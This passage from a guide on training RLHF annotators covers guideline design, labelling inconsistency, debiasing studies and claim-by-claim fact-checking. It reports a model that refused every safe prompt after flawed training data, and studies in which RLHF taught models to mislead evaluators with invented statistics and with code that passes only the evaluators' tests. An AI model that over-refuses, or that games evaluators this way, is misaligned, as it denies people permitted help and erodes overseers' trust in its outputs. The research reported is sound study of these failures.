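The researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, which the researchers called poor. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, and the figure does not measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. The researchers had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Crowdworkers still preferred the finished model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Loose guidelines can therefore produce a model that annotators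 like, but they are a poor way to get specific behaviour.

DeepMind's 23 rules were longer in total, but an annotator needed only one at a time. Annotators also completed an interactive tutorial and comprehension checks. Even so, Glaese and colleagues report that annotators sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and that some requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

OpenAI's guidelines for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's outputs included both specific rules, such as not completing requests for illegal content, and general ones, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that the company could not predict every input, so it outlined categories instead. Reviewers could ask questions at weekly meetings.

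*‘I can’t answer that’* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that OpenAI published a portion of these guidelines, which date from July 2022 and were updated that December. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* quotes their advice that, on "culture war" topics, ChatGPT should generally write an argument for any position unless it is inflammatory or dangerous. OpenAI defined such positions as those promoting ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life.

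In one of the examples, a user asks for an argument for using more fossil fuels, and ChatGPT should write it "without qualifiers". Critics were complaining at the time that ChatGPT had refused to write one, so even an explicit example does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. The definition also leaves some cases unclear. Whether the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was justified is an ordinary school essay topic, but an argument in favour would defend an action that killed huge numbers of people.

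More recent guidelines have mostly become public by accident. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes 83 pages of safety rules, last updated in July 2024, from the data-labelling company Surge AI. Inc. presents them as guidelines for contract workers, although Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research.

Surge's rules include contrasting examples. A chatbot should refuse to answer "how do I break into an office building?" but may give a general explanation if someone asks how people break into office buildings. It should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, but it may tell an inoffensive joke about gay people because the user could be looking for harmless humour. Such pairs can show where a boundary lies more clearly than a definition can. The guidelines should give a reason for each pair,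 as the joke example does, or annotators may conclude that the words "how do I" make a request dangerous.

Surge also warned workers that they might be misreading the rules or overthinking if they were marking as unsafe responses they personally thought were fine. This is a useful check on excessive caution, but it brings annotators' own opinions back into a task that is supposed to follow a shared standard. Other rules were absolute. Medical advice was "always prohibited", and the chatbot had to refer the user to a professional. If an annotator classed the dementia prompt as a request for medical advice, both responses would break the rule.

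Other leaks contain less detail. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a list, reportedly from Surge, of websites that workers should use or avoid while helping to train Claude. According to *Mercor breach* (2026), a post on ajing's personal blog that analyses leaked Mercor data, some rubrics prohibited the use of language models other than ChatGPT, and OpenAI models graded the annotators' work. If this account is right, some guidelines now have to be clear enough for both people and models to apply.

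These cases can't show how long guidelines should be, because the tasks, annotators and measures of success all differed. The best evidence for detailed guidelines is still Röttger's hate speech experiment, in which annotators with full guidelines agreed far more often than those with a one-sentence definition. But a rule in a long document is useful only if annotators can find it while comparing responses. Teams can put the criteria, priorities and rating scale on a page or two that everyone learns, and keep difficult cases in a searchable reference document.

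### How guidelines go wrong

When instructions leave something out, annotators fill the gap from their own experience. Mu and colleagues describe an experiment in which some annotators ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. The annotators probably thought they were choosing the most caring answer, and their instructions did not cover where the user lived.

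A second mistake in the same project had larger effects. The researchers asked annotators to collect four diverse responses to each prompt and rate them, but didn't specify how often the responses to safe prompts should include an unnecessary refusal, which annotators would then rate badly. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained such an example. Across the safety data, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones.

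The resulting model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed the dataset by replacing one weaker response to each safe prompt with a refusal. Every original rating could have been correct, so checking labels one at a time might never have revealed the problem. The researchers also had to explain what they meant by "diverse" and give examples after annotators had already started.

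Mu and colleagues propose having a language model, rather than annotators, apply explicit rules directly during training. In a human evaluation, the model trained on the corrected human data produced no unsafe responses but wrongly refused about 15% of safe prompts. The model trained with automated rules wrongly refused about 3%, and about 3% of its responses were unsafe. A team that has written a rule precisely enough for all annotators to apply it the same way may no longer need them for that rule. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good, where human preferences remain more useful.

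Examples can mislead annotators as well. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra et al., 2022) studied 14 language datasets with questions or other test items written by crowdworkers. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one dominant word pattern, and about 61% of the crowdworkers' items had the same pattern. In one dataset, every example about the duration of events used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the collected questions. When the researchers collected items for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the dominant patterns were much less common.

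This applies directly when annotators write their own prompts, as in one version of Mercor's workflow. It is only indirect evidence about choosing between responses, but the danger is similar. If the longer response wins in eight of ten examples, an annotator who always picks the longer one will get eight right and may carry the habit into paid work. Teams should vary the length, tone and format of the winning responses. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each annotator a different random sample from a growing and varied pool of examples, and checking the collected data for patterns from the instructions. Adding more examples was not always enough, since some datasets with relatively many still amplified the pattern.

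### No Vehicles in the Park

Even a complete and clearly worded rule leaves hard cases. The tutorial write-up illustrates this with "No Vehicles in the Park", an online exercise based on an example that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous in 1958. Players read short scenarios and decide whether each breaks the rule in the title.

A family car on the lawn obviously breaks a rule against vehicles in the park. A child's toy car is harder to judge, because people disagree about whether it is a vehicle. Defining a vehicle as anything with a motor that carries a person would ban motorised wheelchairs and allow a horse and carriage. A better definition would correct those results but probably create new borderline cases.

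An ambulance causes a different problem, because everyone agrees that it is a vehicle, but few people would want to keep it out when someone in the park is having a heart attack. A player who answers that the ambulance doesn't break the rule may mean that it should be allowed in. Annotators can also confuse what a rule says with what it should allow, so guidelines should explain what to do when the wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose.

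One of Sparrow's rules forbids financial advice but allows answers to general questions about investment. A response to "Should people near retirement own fewer shares?" could count as either. If annotators know that the rule's purpose is to stop Sparrow from directing an individual's savings, they can reasonably allow a general answer. OpenAI similarly uses the preamble to its Model Spec to help resolve ambiguity in how the Spec applies. Stating the purpose gives annotators more discretion, which may make them agree less often. For a narrow rule where mistakes would be dangerous, the team may prefer that annotators follow the wording and refer exceptions to the designers.

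### Revising the guidelines after a pilot

A pilot is the best time to find these problems, because the team can still throw away all the labels. Random pairs alone will often miss rare problems. If a gap in the guidelines affects 2% of pairs, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one affected pair (1 − 0.98^100). If it affects 0.5%, the chance is 39%.

1. Choose perhaps 100 random pairs and add as many in which the criteria are likely to conflict. Have at least three annotators label each pair independently and write down their reasons. The designers should label the same pairs without seeing the annotators' answers.
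2. Review the pairs on which annotators disagree, and also those on which they agree with each other but not with the designers. An agreement score would miss the second group.
3. Use the written reasons to find the cause of each difference, and change the guidelines only if they are at fault.

| Cause | Example from the dementia pair | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | An annotator thinks the chatbot is talking to the father | Correct the annotator; improve the layout if others make the same mistake |
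| Unclear term | An annotator thinks "mislead the user" includes misleading the father | Define "user" |
| Missing priority | Response A follows the request and Response B avoids a lie | Say which matters more, and when |
| Missing rule | Nothing covers lies that a user will tell someone else | Add a rule, its purpose and two contrasting examples |
| Unwanted result | A ban on medical advice rules out both responses | Narrow the ban |
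| Disagreement among designers | The designers also split between A and B | Mark the pair as a contested case |

4. Make the smallest change that fixes the problem, and record the date, the reason and the pairs that prompted it. Then apply the new wording to the old pairs to see whether it changes any labels that were already right.
5. Test the revised guidelines on new pairs with annotators who did not take part in the first round. The original annotators may remember the discussion and do well even if the text is still unclear.
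6. Check the dataset as a whole. Count how often the longer response wins and how often a refusal appears as the better or the worse response. If possible, train a small model on the pilot data, since Mu and colleagues discovered their refusal problem only after training.
7. Begin paid production when new pairs mostly reveal disagreements that the designers cannot settle either. Continue to review a sample of labels every week, as Mu and colleagues did. When a rule changes, send the new version to every annotator and relabel or discard the earlier pairs it affects.

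## Teaching annotators the psychology of judgement

An annotator can understand every rule in the guidelines and still choose Response A in the dementia pair on Monday and Response B on Thursday. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied this instability since the 1960s, and a course could teach annotators the findings. It is less clear that knowing the theory makes judgement steadier.

### Where unstable labels come from

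People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people's answers to the same political question on different occasions were only weakly related, and that many people seemed to answer at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option. An annotator who has to pick the better of two explanations of Portuguese inheritance law may also have no opinion.

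In other cases people care about the question but have not settled on an answer. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. One sign of this is that people may choose one option in a direct comparison but score the other higher, as Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in 1971. This matters for projects like InstructGPT, whose annotators both scored and ranked responses.

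The wording of a question can change a preference that someone constructs on the spot. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently depending on whether a problem describes the same outcomes in terms of lives saved or deaths. Expertise offers little protection, since McNeil and colleagues found in 1982 that doctors' choices of treatment, like patients', depended on whether they read survival rates or death rates.

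The order of questions also affects judgement. An annotator who has just labelled a pair in which a man wants help lying to his confused uncle about money may see the dementia prompt as another request to deceive a vulnerable person. After a pair about comforting a frightened child, the annotator may see it as a request for kindness. If every annotator sees the pairs in the same order, their labels may all be biased in the same direction. Shuffling the pairs separately for each annotator turns much of this shared bias into random error, which does less damage.

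Annotators who each judge consistently can also disagree because they use the same word to mean different things. In *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. This problem is called measurement non-invariance.

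### How much instability there is

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types and give examples of each from people who scored the same chatbot response more than once:

- **Non-attitude:** the annotator has no preference. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preference:** the annotator builds a preference from whatever stands out at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.
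- **Measurement artefact:** the score reflects confusion or carelessness. One person gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question.
- **Genuine preference:** the annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled. One person gave 63 and then 85 to a response that agreed with a political statement about people who lead insurrections.

Four consistency checks have been proposed. Repeating an item later can reveal non-attitudes, and changing only its wording can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two responses can expose annotators who are not reading carefully. Comparing answers to related items shows whether an annotator holds a coherent position. None of these checks catches someone who consistently uses an unusual definition of "helpful". To find that person, a team needs interviews, written reasons or a statistical comparison of how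 different groups answer the same item.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to two public datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. Annotators were inconsistent on 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

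These rates probably overstate the problem. In just over half of the 136 PRISM cases, the two responses were not identical, so there may have been a good reason to score them differently. Four of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms also differed in ways that should affect the rating. For example, both prompts in one pair were about gaining children's trust online, but one concerned under-12s and the other teenagers.

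The stricter comparisons are more informative. In 44 PRISM cases, one annotator gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They looked only at inconsistent cases, so these numbers do not measure how common each type is overall. They also relied on their own sense of whether anyone could have a real preference about, say, a greeting.

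In PluriHarms, three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating for the reworded version was about 15 points lower, so the wording seems to have mattered. For two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only about one point. The wording did not push ratings in one direction there, and they may simply have been unstable. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats that could show whether they were.

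Preference labels may be steadier than these scores. An annotator who has become more generous since last week will raise the scores of both responses in a pair, leaving the choice between them unchanged. Ghafouri and colleagues also expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

The researchers also measured how much each annotator's harmfulness ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, relative to random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

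PluriHarms has no correct answers to compare the labels with, so this does not mean that 18.6% of them were wrong. A topic can also contain both mild and severe prompts, so an annotator who distinguishes well between them might count as inconsistent. In the detailed results, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half did. Removing a random half would presumably flip some labels too, but the researchers don't say how many. The simulation does show that the choice of annotators can decide a safety label when only a few people vote. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

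Recruiters could not easily screen these annotators out in advance. Demographic, political and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

### Better training or a better question

Training and question design solve different parts of the problem:

| Problem | What training can do | What a better question can do |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator has no opinion | Teach the knowledge or the standard needed to form one | Offer "can't judge"; leave out pairs with nothing to judge |
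| The annotator constructs a preference on the spot | Practise applying the same priority to reworded cases | Say which consideration should decide |
| The annotator misreads the task or scale | Give practice with feedback | Simplify the layout and define each level |
| Annotators define a word differently | Teach one definition | Ask about the specific quality instead |
| Annotators have different values | Teach the designers' standard, if that is what the labels should express | Record the split, if the labels should express annotators' own views |

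The teaching in the first row is unsuitable for surveys of people's own views, where an "I have no view" option is the better remedy.

Repeated items can show whether a project has a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Twenty repeats can expose someone who answers at random, but that is too few to rank careful annotators. If a person gives the same label on 16 of 20 repeats, their true consistency rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

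### Professional philosophers and order effects

*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether knowing theory steadies judgement on moral dilemmas. It compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics. Participants read about a runaway boxcar that was about to kill five people. In one version, someone could divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In another, someone could stop it by pushing a man into its path.

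When participants read about the side track first, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. The order had about the same effect on philosophers as on other academics. Philosophers were also sensitive to framing. When asked to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, 79% of philosophers took the risk if the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did if they were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

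The effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said they had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long and were less likely to rate the two boxcar cases as equal (39% versus 54%), but the order effect did not shrink. Asking annotators to slow down may likewise change their labels without making those labels more consistent.

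The psychologist David Mandel suggests that the framing effect could be rational, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the wording should then have had the same effect whether it came first or second, but its effect was weaker when it came second.

Another reply is that philosophers may resist some effects and not others. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects in a preregistered study. Framing influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But when the question was about diverting a shark, only laypeople's answers depended on whether it mentioned the swimmers who would be saved or the fisherman who would be killed. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a real advantage for philosophers, though they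 concede that the result would not survive a correction for testing several effects. They add that nobody can tell by reflection alone which effects philosophers will resist.

The comparison with annotators is imperfect because the philosophers were giving their own verdicts on dilemmas with no agreed answer, whereas annotators who apply a shared standard can consult the guidelines. Philosophers also rarely find out that the order of two cases has changed their verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback, might work better than instruction and reflection.

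### Training that includes practice

Experiments on training people to avoid predictable errors of judgement, known as debiasing, support the suggestion about feedback. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game that took about an hour. Both explained three biases and ways to avoid them. The game also led players into biased decisions, showed them how biased they had been and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback.

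The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the belief that one is less biased than other people, and the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances. The second covered anchoring on the first piece of information, assuming others think as one does, and judging probability by resemblance to a typical case. The table gives the reduction in overall bias as Cohen's d, the change in the average score in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

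| Experiment | Training | Straight afterwards | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (243 people) | Game | 1.68 | 1.11 after 8 weeks |
| First | Video | 0.69 | 0.66 after 8 weeks |
| Second (238 people) | Game | 1.74 | 1.16 after 12 weeks |
| Second | Video | 1.75 | 1.07 after 12 weeks |

There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly, but that cannot easily explain why the game worked better than the video in the first experiment. Recognising biases is evidently a different skill from avoiding them, since video viewers were better at recognising biases straight after training (an average of 69 out of 100, against 59 for game players) but showed more bias in their own answers.

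Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the benefit appears when nobody mentions bias. They offered the first game to business students in Paris. In an apparently unrelated class, the students decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case favoured racing, but anyone who compared two charts could see that the engine would almost certainly fail.

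In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8% of the 182 students who had already played the game made the wrong choice, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not, a relative reduction of 19%. The abstract originally gave 29%, but the journal's current version gives the lower figure. Among students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose wrongly, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained within the previous 11 days. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 57 students were in the group that trained earlier, so the effect may have faded somewhat.

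Students' schedules determined who trained before the case, a weaker design than random assignment. Sellier and colleagues found a similar benefit when they compared only students who played the game within a few days before or after the case. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (2021), a systematic review, cautions that the students may have learned a narrow trick for testing hypotheses rather than a general resistance to confirmation bias.

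Longer courses can have more durable effects. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning*, report effects above 0.80 for four biases up to 16 months after a semester of training. Students learned rules and practised recognising situations in which they tended to forget them. The course did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely.

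The wider evidence suggests smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. The researchers call the effects modest in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* and say that students need plenty of practice and immediate feedback. According to the University of Queensland (2025), training on a range of biases helped most.

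None of this research tested preference labelling, and most of the test problems had a right answer. The findings probably apply best to errors that annotators can recognise as errors, such as preferring a longer response that contains no more information. They provide little evidence about whether training would make annotators more consistent when choosing between a candid response and a comforting one.

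Theory may still help by giving annotators a shared vocabulary. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of human values from work in philosophy and related fields. After several rounds of discussion and practice, five researchers used the list to label 200 items from an RLHF dataset. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.85 (Krippendorff's alpha). But they labelled which value a text expressed rather than which response was better, and no comparison group worked without the list.

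### Correcting for bias in the reward model

A developer can also leave the annotators alone and give suspect labels less weight. The Bradley-Terry formula can include a rationality parameter, β, which represents how reliably annotators choose the response with the higher score:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(a − b))

If β is 1, this is the usual formula. If β is 0, every choice is a coin toss. Developers normally use one value for all labels. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead have a language model estimate the probability D that a bias influenced each label, and then set

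β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls as D rises. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a 30% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.88, and one with a 70% chance gets 0.12.

Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer, one chooses a sound answer, and the reward model starts by scoring both equally. Each label shifts the scores in proportion to its β. With a single β for everyone, the three biased labels outweigh the sound one, whatever its value. With separate values of 0.12 for each biased label and 0.88 for the sound one, the biased labels total only 0.36, so the sound answer gets the higher score. The method can't correct the bias if nobody chooses the sound answer, because there is no sound label to weight more heavily.

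Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training, 67.6% after training with adjusted values of β, and about 2% after training with a fixed β.

The method depends on the judging model recognising the bias. It raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy. For four types that the judge detected little better than chance, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues had also calibrated this judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias, a step that requires knowing which answers are biased.

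Nobody can supply such examples for the dementia pair without first deciding whether the comforting lie is acceptable. A judging model that treated sympathy for the father as a bias would give less weight to every annotator who chose Response A. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence works well for errors about probability but poorly for disagreements about values.

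Ghafouri and colleagues object to purely statistical corrections for a separate reason, which is that a constructed preference contains some information about what a person values, while a non-attitude contains none. The two therefore need different treatment even if they look equally noisy. Adjusting β cannot replace asking a better question, so it is most useful for data that a team has already collected and for biases with a clear right answer.

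### A short psychology module

The evidence favours a practical session of about 90 minutes over a lecture. No one has tested this exact design on annotators, but the research above gives some support for each part.

1. **Show annotators their own inconsistencies.** Before the session, have them label about 15 pairs twice, at least a day apart, with the responses swapped and the pairs in a different order. Show each person privately which labels changed. People tend to think that bias affects others more than themselves, and their own results are harder to dismiss than a famous experiment.
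2. **Explain the causes briefly.** Spend about 15 minutes on non-attitudes, constructed preferences, framing and order effects, and different meanings of the same word. Illustrate each with a preference pair. The boxcar and most of the history can stay out.
3. **Practise a routine.** For each pair, annotators name the criterion in the guidelines that decides it and give the best reason for choosing the other response. They then ask whether they would make the same choice if both responses were equally long. Use pairs with clear answers, cover several biases and give feedback immediately. A list of errors to avoid, as in traditional rater error training, is not enough.
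4. **Teach annotators when not to choose.** They should know how to mark a pair they cannot judge and how to report a word that the guidelines leave unclear. They should also know that fatigue and time pressure can make their labels less reliable however well they understand the theory.

A short refresher after about two months is sensible, because in the first experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, the game's effect on confirmation bias fell from 1.09 to 0.58 within eight weeks. Annotators giving their own views should skip the third step because it could change those views.

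## Teaching annotators to judge truth and confidence

The dementia pair gives an annotator almost nothing to look up. Many other pairs depend on facts, so the annotator has to judge whether a response's claims are true and whether the evidence justifies its confidence. People who work on AI safety often call this practical skill epistemics, after the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge.

Suppose the daughter asks another question: "We live in England and Dad has just had a dementia diagnosis. Does he have to stop driving?" One response is confident: "Yes. A dementia diagnosis automatically ends his licence, and 94% of people with dementia fail a road test." The other is cautious: "Not necessarily. He has to tell the DVLA, which issues licences, and it decides whether he can carry on. I'm not sure how long that takes." The cautious response is correct, and the 94% figure is made up.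 But an annotator in a hurry could easily choose the confident response because it gives a one-word answer and supports it with a number.

### How wrong answers get past annotators

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much an assertive tone hides errors. They had five language models write product descriptions, how-to guides and news summaries, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves.

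| Tone | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about a fifth of the faulty responses written in an ordinary tone and a tenth of the authoritative ones, compared with more than half of the cautious ones. The figures rest on roughly 60 responses per tone, and the researchers were testing their own hypothesis, but neither fact easily explains such a wide gap.

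Telling annotators to check facts achieves little if they earn more by skipping the checks. The crowdworkers' instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60p per pair and earned a median of over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in two responses.

First impressions also seemed to affect how crowdworkers checked facts. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though an irrelevant statement can be true. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators could reduce this problem.

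RLHF can make this problem worse, because it rewards answers that look right whether or not they are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

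| Task and source of the reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Wrong outputs evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; public votes on chatbot answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions; people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs; the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but their wrong answers were better presented. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness in the first row fell by 1.8 points. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was plausible. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of its made-up statistics. In one programming example, the program written after RLHF passed every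 test the evaluators thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

The evaluators tried as hard as before, but the time limit meant they could only skim, since most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read one of these passages. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits or more capable evaluators, so their experiment can't show how much training would have helped.

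### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but annotators still miss errors. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers. The students and researchers had to consult at least one source. The annotators reviewed each answer section by section, and GPT-5 looked for errors separately.

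Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, most of which the annotators had disagreed about or GPT-5 alone had flagged. They found errors in 703. On average, the first annotators had marked an error in only about 17% of those 703 sections, while GPT-5 had marked one in 75%. Nearly half the sections were reviewed only because GPT-5 had flagged them, which biases both figures in its favour. The experts also read comments describing the suspected errors, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, some medical knowledge and a careful layout were evidently not enough for the first annotators to notice every error.

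Other recent work suggests why. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that this overreliance also occurs in languages other than English. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also increased unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements).

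Knowing where a text came from can distort judgement too. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that labels such as "written by AI" biased people's judgements of faulty reasoning more than language models' judgements. Annotators should therefore not see which model wrote a response.

### Checking a response claim by claim

A course can start by teaching annotators to split a response into claims that could each be true or false. *AutoData* (2026) gives a usable definition of these claims, though the definition is meant to instruct an AI model. They include dates, numbers, named people and places, events, and who said or invented something. Opinions and vague generalisations do not count, and bad reasoning from correct facts is a separate kind of error. The confident driving response contains two claims, one about the licence and one about road tests.

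*AutoData* also tells the model to report only errors it is confident about, because false alarms are worse than misses. Annotators should instead note their doubts as well, since the studies above suggest that they mostly err by missing things.

Annotators don't have time to check every claim, so they should start where the two responses contradict each other, since at least one must be wrong. They can then ask what the user would do differently if a claim were false. For example, if the claim that a diagnosis automatically ends a driving licence is false, the father might sell his car for no reason. Annotators can check this claim on the government's website in a minute or two. If it is false, the 94% figure hardly matters.

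Annotators should look outside the response for confirmation, because a chatbot can invent a quotation or pick a real one that misleads. They should also check an important claim in the response they already prefer. It helps to record the results before choosing a winner. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, people who first looked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked almost every type of error more closely. But listing errors, like having to write out reasons, may draw attention away from other qualities.

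Annotators next learn to compare a response's stated confidence with the evidence. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a rating template that treats a response without any hedging as confident and separates responses that say exactly what they are unsure about from those that hedge vaguely. The cautious driving response hedges well because it states the duty to tell the DVLA firmly and expresses doubt only about the waiting time. Adding "rules can vary and I may be wrong" to every claim would have left it just as true but much less useful. Annotators who learn this distinction are less likely to reward the blanket hedging that InstructGPT showed when asked about a cannonball and a pumpkin.

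In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), annotators were instructed to judge whether the wording helps a user decide how far to rely on the information. *MetaFaith* (2025) showed annotators three answers to each question from each version of an assistant. Annotators can then see when a version gives three different answers with equal certainty, which they could not see from a single response.

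People read different levels of confidence into words like "probably". In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), ten crowdworkers in each of seven languages gave the lowest and highest confidence that an AI model's wording seemed to express. Even after the researchers removed unreliable workers, some people's ranges did not overlap. A team can avoid much of this disagreement by agreeing on rough meanings, such as 60–85% for "probably", and practising with them.

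When annotators mark a pair as one they cannot judge, they should write down what they checked, so that a reviewer can tell whether they found no good source for a claim or never looked it up. Checking and recording take time, and paying by the pair discourages both. Hourly pay or a separate allowance for checking is better.

### What forecasting tournaments show

No controlled study appears to have tested such a course with preference annotators. The best evidence that brief training can improve judgements about uncertain facts comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, in which volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date.

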